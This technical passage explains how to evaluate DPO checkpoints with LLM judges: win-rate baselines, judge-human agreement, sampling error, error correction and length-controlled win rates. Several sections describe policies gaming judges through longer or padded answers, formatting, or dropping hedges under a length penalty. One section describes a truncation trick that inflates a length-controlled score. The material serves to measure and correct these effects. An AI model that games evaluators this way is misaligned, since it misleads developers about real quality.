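The wording of the judge prompt can change the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues tried two prompts for comparing summaries of forum posts. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 judged which summary better covered the post's most important points. The concise prompt added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details. With both prompts, GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence comparison and then, on a new line, only "A" or "B". Switching from the simple prompt to the concise one raised one win rate from 47 to 54 percent.

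Win rates also depend on how ties are counted. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), people compared two DPO models, one trained on labels from a small classifier and the other on random labels. They preferred the classifier-labelled model on 42 percent of pairs and the randomly labelled one on 28 percent, and called the other 30 percent ties. The classifier-labelled model's win rate is 57 percent if a tie counts as half a win, 60 percent if ties are dropped, and 42 percent if they count as losses. Some judge prompts don't allow ties. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of DPO with newly labelled pairs during training, the judge can only return a 0 or a 1, so it has to pick a winner even when a pair is close, for reasons that may have little to do with quality.

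### What the baseline does to the number

A win rate against human-written answers or a dataset's chosen answers shows whether the policy beats the people or models that wrote them. In the original DPO paper, the DPO policy won about 61 percent of the time against human-written summaries of Reddit posts. On news articles, which it had not trained on, it won only 36 percent of comparisons with the reference summaries. Both the prompts and the baseline had changed, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of either.

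Such baselines can also contain errors. In one dialogue example from that paper, the question is what 7 plus 2 is, and the dataset's chosen answer is 11. The DPO policy answered nine, then rambled about an invented method for memorizing numbers. GPT-4 preferred the dataset's answer, calling it direct and accurate.

If win rate is measured against the reference model, an untrained policy starts at 50 percent by symmetry, and anything above that is a gain from training. This works well for a drift plot, but win rates against different starting models can't be compared. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports win rates of 62 percent for a one-billion-parameter model and 63.4 percent for an eight-billion-parameter one, each against its own starting point, and warns against comparing them across sizes.

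A strong fixed model gives every policy the same opponent, but it makes improvements in weak policies harder to detect. On AlpacaEval, the small model Alpaca-7B wins only 2.6 percent of the time. If training raised its odds of winning by half, its win rate would rise to about 3.9 percent, a gain of 2.2 standard errors on 805 prompts, assuming each verdict is a plain win or loss. The same improvement in odds would raise a 50 percent win rate to 60 percent, a gain of 5.7 standard errors.

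Changing the baseline can change which of two policies looks better. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that is optimal against one baseline is optimal against all of them, but this doesn't extend to imperfect policies. For example, suppose a steady policy's answers always have a reward of 1, while an erratic policy's answers have a reward of 3 half the time and −1.5 the other half. Against a weak baseline with reward 0, the steady policy wins 73 percent of the time and the erratic one 57 percent. Against a strong baseline with reward 3, the steady policy wins 12 percent of the time and the erratic one 26 percent. Every checkpoint in a run should therefore be compared against the same stored baseline answers.

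### How often judges agree with people

The original DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, includes an early check of this kind. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a computer science background, each compared 25 pairs of summaries. Each pair contained one summary from PPO at temperature 0 and one from the DPO policy, the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, or PPO at temperature 1. The LLM judge was a version of GPT-4 from March 2023.

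| Percent | DPO | SFT model | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, human raters | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| Agreement, human and GPT-4 (concise) | 67 | 79 | 85 |
| Agreement, human and human | 65 | not measured | 87 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and all three sets of win rates put the policies in the same order, so Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable proxy. But GPT-4 scored all three policies lower than people did, by 11 points for the SFT model even with the better prompt. With the simple prompt, the DPO policy lost to PPO because GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

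Raw agreement also rises when one side wins most of the comparisons. Two raters who chose independently, at the human and GPT-4 win rates in the last column, would agree on 75 percent of pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For the concise prompt, kappa is about 0.40 for PPO at temperature 1 and 0.33 for DPO, a much smaller gap than between the raw agreement rates of 85 and 67 percent.

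People usually quote LLM judges as agreeing with human preferences over 80 percent of the time on general chat tasks. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) attributes this figure to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that people in the same study agreed with each other on about 81 percent of pairs without ties and 63 percent with ties. Agreement above 80 percent therefore matches human consistency, but only on pairs where everyone had a preference.

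Recent validation studies are mostly narrow, and their results depend on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 online participants compared arguments about a ban on single-use plastics. The judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with the majority 72 percent of the time, while two participants agreed with each other only 56 percent of the time. Those figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority vote averages out individual noise. A fairer test in the study leaves out one participant and compares how well that person and the judge match the rest. The judge did at least as well as the participant 84.1 percent of the time, but this standard is easy to meet when participants agree with each other so little.

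The label-propagation study checked a judge on models trained with DPO and IPO. Four annotators rated 250 pairs, and their results agreed with the judge's on which model was better in all six comparisons. With roughly 42 pairs per comparison, this agreement supports the judge's choice of the better model but provides little evidence about the size of the difference.

LLM judges can also be tested on whether they rank models as people do. Across 38 models, AlpacaEval's raw win rates have a rank correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous pairs of answers, but those models differ widely in ability. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, had newer judges rank six older models whose win rates among Arena users ranged from 21 to 85 percent. Over 100 random splits of the data, GPT-4.1 reproduced the exact human order 86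 times, Claude Haiku 4.5 seven times and Gemini 3 Flash never. The closest two of those six models were 5.8 points apart, and neighbouring checkpoints in a DPO run can easily be closer than that.

LLM judges also disagree more when the models they compare are similar. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), judges gave the same verdict 78 percent of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.39, and agreement was lowest when they compared two sizes of Qwen3. Neighbouring checkpoints are probably at least as hard to tell apart.

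Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges without special training predicted human labels less well than a single eight-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human judgments better than one large judge did. It also cites a study of two small judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with human ratings, so repeating a judgment can't replace comparing it with people's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that training a judge is generally unnecessary, except for tasks that depend on private information. The advertising result suggests that unusual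 preferences can be another exception.

### Position, style and judge version

Some judges favour an answer because of its position. Suppose a judge decides correctly on 80 percent of pairs and picks the first answer on the rest. A policy whose true win rate is 60 percent then scores 68 if its answer always comes first and 48 if it always comes second. Randomizing the order gives 58. This removes the systematic advantage but still pulls the win rate toward 50, so differences between checkpoints look smaller than they are.

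Judging every pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie also gives 58 on average, with less noise. This takes twice as many calls and shows how often the verdict depends on order. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports that its judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 79.5 to 83.3 percent of pairs.

Judges also tend to prefer their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports that later work traced this preference to familiarity, so a judge can also favor another model's text if it resembles the judge's usual style. A constant bias would do little harm when comparing checkpoints, but DPO changes a policy's style during training, so a win rate can rise because the answers have become more familiar to the judge.

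The judge may also change. A model name without a date can point to different versions over time, so *SP^2DPO* (2026) records the exact judge identifier and the version of the benchmark code. If the judge changes partway through a project, the developer should rescore every checkpoint with the new version, which is easy if the answers were saved.

### When the labeller is also the judge

Developers often have an LLM label the preference pairs. If they use the same model as judge, the win rate measures how well the policy matches the labeller's preferences. In the terms of the overoptimization experiments, the proxy has replaced the gold measure. Suppose the labeller prefers answers that begin by restating the question, but people don't care. DPO then trains the policy to restate questions, which raises the win rate without improving quality as people judge it.

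A shared judge still has some use because it scores the policy's own answers, which the training loss never does. A falling win rate is informative because it means the policy has become worse by the standard it trained on, but a rising one is much weaker evidence about true quality.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a related effect. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The same three large models then judged pairs of these students. The leakage score for two judges is the average percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the mean of both judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student 60 percent and the other's 40, the score is 20 percent. Averaged over two benchmarks, the scores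 were:

| Data generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score only detects disagreement between judges, so two judges with the same preferences would score zero even if both were biased. The near-zero scores in the last row therefore don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were unbiased. The bias was greater when synthetic answers made up more of the training data and when the generator and the judge were more closely related, so a different model from the same family is not a fully independent judge.

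These student models learned by imitating whole answers. A labeller that only picks between two existing answers passes on less of its style, so the effect may be smaller in DPO. But DPO trains directly on the labeller's choices, including its mistakes.

A measure that needs no judge can help show whether a higher win rate reflects better answers. *Grounding Language Models in Speech* describes a DPO run on 89 judge-labelled pairs, after which the policy's answers won 83.3 percent of held-out comparisons, counting ties as half. A separate measure of repetition, the flaw the judges had mentioned most, fell from 0.114 to zero. The policy had learned to avoid something the labeller disliked and most readers would probably dislike too. Without such a measure, the safest course is to use a judge from another model family and check a sample of its verdicts against human ones.

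### Sampling error and paired comparisons

With $n$ prompts and a plain win or loss on each, the standard error of a win rate $W$ is $\sqrt{W(1-W)/n}$. At 50 percent it comes to:

| Prompts | 256 | 805 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error (points) | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 95 percent interval (points) | ±6.1 | ±3.5 | ±2.2 |

The 83.3 percent win rate in the previous example came from only 24 comparisons, and its 95 percent interval ran from 70.8 to 93.8.

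The difference between two checkpoints' win rates is noisier than either win rate. On separate sets of 256 prompts, its standard error is about 4.4 points. Using the same prompts for both reduces this, because differences in how hard the prompts are for the baseline affect both checkpoints alike. Only prompts on which the two verdicts differ contribute to the difference. Suppose checkpoint A wins and B loses on 17 percent of prompts, and the reverse happens on 13 percent. The difference is 4 points, and its standard error on 256 prompts is 3.4. This difference would reach two standard errors with about 750 shared prompts, or with 1,250 prompts per checkpoint if the sets are separate.

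Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate. This adds a bias, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably too high. If five checkpoints are equally good and the judge gives any two of them different verdicts on 30 percent of 256 prompts, the highest win rate will be about 2.8 points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of prompts gives an unbiased estimate of its win rate.

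### Correcting for judge error

More prompts don't remove a judge's systematic errors. Let $q_1$ be the share of pairs the judge awards to the policy among those where people prefer the policy's answer. Let $q_0$ be the share it awards to the baseline among those where people prefer the baseline's. These are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The expected judge win rate is

$$W_{\text{judge}} = q_1 W + (1-q_0)(1-W).$$

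If the judge is right 80 percent of the time in both directions and the true win rate is 60 percent, this gives $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$. Solving for $W$ reverses the error:

$$W = \frac{W_{\text{judge}} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.56 - 0.2}{0.6} = 0.60.$$

The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. At $J = 0.6$, a true gain of 10 points appears as 6. If the judge's errors are asymmetric, the bias can go the other way. Lee and colleagues give an example with $q_0 = 0.7$ and $q_1 = 0.9$, where the raw score is too high for every true rate below 75 percent.

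The developer needs human labels for some of the pairs to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$. Errors in these estimates carry over into the corrected win rate, and dividing by $J$ magnifies them. Suppose the judge is right 80 percent of the time, the true win rate is 60 percent, and people have labelled 200 pairs. The corrected win rate then has a standard error of 7.0 points with 256 judged prompts, and 4.7 points even with unlimited judged prompts. Estimating the win rate from the 200 human labels alone gives a smaller standard error of 3.5 points.

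Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal error rates must be right more than 85.4 percent of the time before the corrected score can be more precise than the human labels behind it. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval comparisons.

The noise can also make rankings worse. In the test with six models, the correction raised exact agreement with the human order from 7 to 40 percent of splits for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from zero to 37 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it from 86 to 46 percent for GPT-4.1. The correction helped GPT-4.1 as well once 40 percent of pairs were human-labelled instead of 10 percent.

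Another estimator, PPI++, starts from the human win rate on the labelled pairs and adds a weighted adjustment, the judge's win rate on all pairs minus its win rate on the labelled ones. In the 200-label example, with unlimited judged prompts and the best weight, the standard error is about 2.8 points. However, PPI++ generally needs human labels for every checkpoint, whereas the correction based on $q_0$ and $q_1$ can in principle reuse one calibration for all of them.

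That reuse is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every checkpoint. The human study in the DPO paper gives reason to doubt this, because its win rates and agreement figures imply different approximate error rates for GPT-4 on different policies. With the concise prompt, GPT-4's specificity was about 65 percent for the DPO policy and 91 percent for the SFT model. GPT-4 gave the SFT model a win rate of 32 percent, and correcting it with the DPO policy's error rates gives −7 percent, while human raters gave 43 percent. One likely reason the error rates differ is that the DPO policy and its opponent were closely matched, which made people's preferences less certain.

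DPO can also change the judge's error rates by teaching the policy to write answers that fool the judge. Suppose the true win rate falls from 60 to 55 percent late in a run, while the judge's specificity falls from 80 to 70 percent. The raw score rises from 56 to 57.5 percent, and correcting it with the old error rates enlarges this false improvement to a rise from 60 to 62.5 percent.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data, where judges graded two models' answers to exam questions as right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and a comparison with shared calibration ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. A shared calibration is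 justified only if that interval includes zero, and even then a small sample can hide a real difference. For a DPO run, this means collecting some human labels on a late checkpoint as well as an early one.

### Human raters, reward models and checkable tasks

An LLM judge isn't the only way to score a checkpoint.

| Measure | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | One or two model calls per prompt | Flaws it shares with the labeller |
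| Human raters | High, and slow to repeat | Plausible factual errors, small differences |
| Held-out reward model | One pass per answer | Flaws absent from its training data |
| Checkable tasks | Very low once the tasks exist | Tone, helpfulness, open-ended quality |

All the validation studies use human raters as the standard, but routine checks would need many of them. Rating 256 answers from each of five checkpoints would take about 51 volunteers at the DPO study's rate of 25 comparisons per person, with only one opinion on each pair. Human judgments are also imperfect, and Dubois and colleagues treat Chatbot Arena only as a "silver standard" because its users may reward surface features over accuracy.

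A held-out reward model is one that played no part in labelling the training data. It takes little compute to run and needs no baseline answer. Its average score is equivalent to a rescaled win rate if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, as Zhang and Ranganath note, but real preferences may not. A reward model trained on similar preference data is also likely to share the labeller's systematic errors, and it may be unreliable on answers unlike those it trained on, which DPO policies with high drift tend to produce.

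Tasks with checkable answers don't need a judge. IFEval, for example, uses fixed rules to check whether an answer followed instructions. Such tests can reveal damage that a win rate misses. In the speech experiment, accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU went from 49.8 to 49.0 percent, a change within noise, so the higher win rate did not come with a clear loss of knowledge. But these tests can't show whether people would prefer the new answers.

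Human labels are most useful on the few checkpoints that matter most. The judge can score the whole run, and people can then label 200 pairs each from the reference model and the chosen checkpoint, which would take 16 volunteers at the same rate. Those labels provide a direct estimate of the improvement and a test of whether the judge's error rates changed during training.

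## Controlling judge scores for answer length

The judge's length bias needs separate treatment because DPO tends to make answers longer. If the judge favours long answers, a checkpoint's win rate can rise when its answers get longer but no better. Researchers correct for this by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts and using it to predict the verdicts for answers of equal length. The correction does well in several tests, but it can remove real improvements along with the bias.

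### Answers that keep growing

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on two public datasets, one of dialogues and one of Reddit summaries. Chosen answers were about 5 percent longer than rejected ones in the dialogues and 8 percent longer in the summaries, but the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

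Park and colleagues also followed one dialogue run at $\beta = 0.1$ over two epochs, with GPT-4 as the judge. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the win rate peaked and answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Length and KL kept rising for the rest of the run, with no further gain in win rate. They suspect that the policy quickly learned to write long answers, which raised its win rate with GPT-4, and never learned the subtler preferences in the data.

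To test this, they subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. When the chosen answer is longer, the new term already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair pushes the policy less. When the chosen answer is shorter, the pair pushes it more. In the dialogue run, the penalty kept length almost flat and the win rate rose throughout. The final checkpoint beat the ordinary run's at less than 40 percent of its KL and little more than half its length.

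The results of the wider sweep were less dramatic. At a given $\beta$, the penalty raised win rates slightly on dialogue and lowered them slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Still, answers became much shorter with little loss in win rate, even though the judge favours longer answers.

One possible reason that a 5 percent difference in the data doubles the length of the output is that a log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms to each update. This is likelier than the explanation in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which argues that length skews training because the slope of the loss is steeper with respect to the probability of the less probable answer, usually the longer one. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and a small adjustment changes an improbable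 answer's probability by a proportionally smaller amount. The two effects cancel, so the slope is equally steep with respect to both log-probabilities.

### Length and the implicit reward

Park and colleagues also regressed the implicit reward on answer length. They found little or no correlation on dataset answers, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variance in reward on the policy's own answers. They interpreted this as a bias that appears only outside the training data.

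In the 2024 overoptimization paper, Rafailov and colleagues extended this to several model sizes and KL budgets. For each checkpoint they sampled answers to held-out prompts and regressed the log-ratio $h(y)$ on length:

$$h(y) = \hat\gamma\,|y| + \epsilon.$$

Length explained much more of the log-ratio for the one-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and it explained more for every model size when the KL budget was tighter. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy relies on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or cannot move far from the reference model.

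Some correlation would appear even without any preference for length, because each token in the policy's own answers adds a non-negative amount to the log-ratio on average. In the earlier example, each token adds an average of 0.368 nats. If that policy's answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and the policy and the reference model end answers in the same way, length explains about 89 percent of the variance in the log-ratio, even though training has not changed the length of answers. The comparison between model sizes is therefore more informative than the percentages, though it could also partly reflect how evenly each model's drift spreads over tokens.

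Overoptimization also has causes other than length. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries with the length penalty and found that its win rate still rose and then fell as KL grew. The penalty may have made the decline worse. At low KL, the penalized policies had lower raw win rates than the unpenalized ones, although they did better after a correction for length.

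### Setting the length term to zero

Most length corrections follow Dubois and colleagues, who ask what the win rate would be if the policy's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For policy $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer is

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(d/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

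Here $d$ is the length of the policy's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of this difference across prompts. The model term measures the policy's overall quality relative to the baseline. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts vary with length. The instruction term accounts for prompts on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$.

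The tanh function is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. The length term is $0.76\,\phi$ when an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and $0.96\,\phi$ when it is two standard deviations longer. The regression assumes that each further increase in length matters less to the judge.

Setting $d$ to zero removes the length term, and averaging the predictions over prompts gives the length-controlled win rate:

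$$W_{\text{LC}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\right].$$

Suppose the instruction term is zero, the model term is −0.4 and the length term is +0.48. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0.08)$, or 52 percent, and the controlled win rate is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40 percent. The policy slightly beats the baseline on raw win rate, but the regression predicts a clear loss at equal length.

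The controlled win rate still passes the two checks given earlier for the raw win rate: swapping the policy and baseline, and comparing the baseline with itself. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties $\gamma_x$ once, using all the models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change older scores.

A developer could exploit an unpenalized version of this regression by cutting most answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that beat the baseline at a similar length. Every shortened answer then loses and most full-length ones win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 percent and the length-controlled rate was 25.9 percent. They therefore added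 a small penalty on $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term first and use length only to explain what remains. The penalty cut the manipulated score to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate, and hardly affected the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated.

### How the correction performed

Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer as concisely as possible, then with as much detail as possible, and compared both with the models' standard answers.

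| Win rate (%) | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

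Changing one sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points and its length-controlled score by about 10. Across all the models tested, length control reduced the standard deviation of a model's three scores, relative to their average, from about 25 percent to 10 percent. Even after correction, Claude 2.1 scored 12 points higher with verbose answers than with concise ones. Some of that difference is real, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

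Controlling for length also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is moderate (bootstrap p = 0.07). The Arena team found that its voters also favour longer answers, so the higher correlation suggests that the judge favoured length more than people did, but not that the controlled score is free of length bias.

The correction changed some models' leaderboard ranks considerably. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were 28 percent longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9 to 30.0 percent and dropped eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent and gained twenty places.

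Dubois and colleagues compared two simpler corrections. The first averages the win rate on prompts where the policy's answer is longer with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. Its correlation was 0.95, but the truncation trick raised its score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. The second divides the win rate by a function of the length difference. Its correlation was 0.96 and truncation raised its score by only 3.6 points, but the result no longer behaves like a win rate.

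### Extra length can carry content

The controlled win rate estimates how a policy would perform at equal length only if the policy could shorten its answers without losing anything of value. Suppose DPO trains a policy to add a worked example whenever someone asks about code. Its answers to those prompts become longer and better, and the judge prefers them because of the example. The regression attributes those wins to length and subtracts a real improvement.

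How often this happens depends on the data. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges' bias toward their own writing, judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores for the same answers. The judges had apparently favoured longer answers because people also considered them better.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested how answer length affects human raters by reversing which answer was longer. In the original comparisons, the answer written to be better was also the longer one 99.3 percent of the time. Among the pairs chosen for the test, people preferred it 70.3 percent of the time. The researchers then regenerated the answers so that the one written to be better was shorter, and its win rate fell to 43.7 percent. If quality adds $Q$ points to a win rate of 50 and length adds or subtracts $L$, then $Q + L = 20.3$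 and $Q - L = -6.3$. Quality therefore adds 7.0 points and length 13.3, so the answer written to be better would win 57 percent of the time at equal length.

But $L$ isn't pure bias. The longer answers may have contained more useful analysis, and rewriting an answer to a word count can change its quality in other ways, as *JudgmentBench* acknowledges. Even an experiment that changes length directly can't cleanly separate bias from quality, and the AlpacaEval regression uses only the lengths that models happen to produce.

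Padding an answer with filler gives a cleaner test of a judge, because the extra words add almost nothing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used this test and also checked whether judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. Llama favoured padded answers most, with a bias score of +0.44, while Claude slightly penalized them, at −0.12. Llama preferred the complete answer in 88 percent of cases and Claude in 96 percent. A value of $\phi$ estimated for one judge can therefore have the wrong sign for another, so a developer who changes judges has to refit the regression as well as rescore the answers.

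Training experiments also suggest that some of the length is worth keeping. Liu and colleagues changed the DPO loss so that tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer count less. They raised the probabilities of those tokens to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is ordinary DPO and 0 ignores the extra tokens. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored best with $\alpha$ at 0.5. Lower values made answers slightly shorter but worsened scores, including the length-controlled win rate.

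### When every answer is longer than the baseline's

If few of the policy's answers are as short as the baseline's, the controlled win rate is a prediction about comparisons that the judge has rarely or never made, and it depends on the tanh curve having the right shape.

In an extreme case, the regression can't estimate the effect of length. Suppose a policy's answers exceed the baseline's by 300 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 60. The ratio $d/s$ is then around 5, and $\tanh(d/s)$ is almost exactly 1 on nearly every prompt. The length term is therefore nearly constant, and the regression can't separate it from the model term. A model term of −0.4 with $\phi = 0.48$ fits the verdicts as well as a model term of 0.08 with $\phi = 0$. The penalty on $\phi$ favours the second solution, so the controlled win rate stays close to the raw 52 percent instead of falling to 40 percent.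 The correction may therefore change the win rate least when DPO has lengthened every answer by a similar amount.

One way to check for both problems is to compare only answers of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) did this to test whether one reward model produced better answers than another or only longer ones. Keeping only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens left 100 to 250 comparisons per setting, and the favoured reward model won 58, 57 and 52 percent of them. This method needs no assumption about how length affects scores. But with so few pairs, 52 percent is indistinguishable from a tie, and the prompts on which two models write equally long answers may not be typical.

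### Formatting, tone and the next shortcut

Controlling for length does not correct for other surface features. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) reports that preference models also favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that biasing less than 1 percent of the training data was enough to create a significant bias. A DPO policy can learn to use these features more while its answers stay the same length.

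A regression that controls for length can also control for formatting. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added answer length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists to the Bradley–Terry regression that ranks models by human votes. They divided the difference in length between two answers by the sum of their lengths, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length was by far the dominant factor. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

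In 2025, Arena's *sentiment control* added emojis and tone to the regression. Voters preferred very positive answers to neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard based on human votes, which controls for length, formatting and loading time.

Controlling for more style features does not separate style from real content. The Arena team points out that explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Style control also cannot make a score reflect qualities the judge never considered. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that judge preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following.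 Even answers with no relevant content can score highly with an LLM judge.

Correcting for one feature can also shift a policy toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this with reinforcement learning. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and subtracted up to 8 reward points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each penalty strength.

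| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a policy penalized for length drops its caveats. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

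A length-controlled win rate adjusts the score without changing the training, but a developer who picks checkpoints or settings by that score also selects for whatever else raises the judge's scores. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature, even if the true reward of every answer is known. Length-controlled AlpacaEval avoids this limitation because it scores the policy's own answers, but it doesn't measure how other features of those answers changed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) in the trained policy's answers.

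### Correcting the checkpoints of one run

The correction can also be used outside AlpacaEval. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same regression to its own trained models. In a DPO run, however, fitting the regression separately to each checkpoint would give each one its own $\phi$ and $s$. The same extra 300 tokens could then lead to different corrections at different checkpoints, and part of any change in the controlled win rate would come from the correction itself.

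A single regression for the whole run avoids this. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) provides a template: it regresses judge scores on an indicator for each method and each model, plus one shared length coefficient. With checkpoints in place of methods, and the logistic form of Dubois and colleagues, the model is

$$q_{c,x} = \sigma\big(\theta_c + \phi \tanh(d_{c,x}/s) + \delta_x\big),$$

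where $\theta_c$ is the strength of checkpoint $c$ against the baseline and $\delta_x$ is an adjustment for prompt $x$. The procedure is:

1. Store the length of every answer next to the judge's verdict, for the reference model as well as each checkpoint.
2. Compute $s$ once from all the length differences together, and fit the regression to all the verdicts.
3. Set every $d_{c,x}$ to zero and average the predictions over prompts to get each checkpoint's controlled win rate.
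4. Resample the prompts many times and refit the regression each time. The spread of the results gives standard errors that include the uncertainty in $\phi$.

Each prompt adjustment $\delta_x$ is estimated from only six verdicts, one for each of the five checkpoints and one for the reference model, so it needs a penalty that shrinks it toward zero. The adjustments are still worth including. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published length correction for reward models and found that it reduced the average correlation between reward and length, pooled over all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction.

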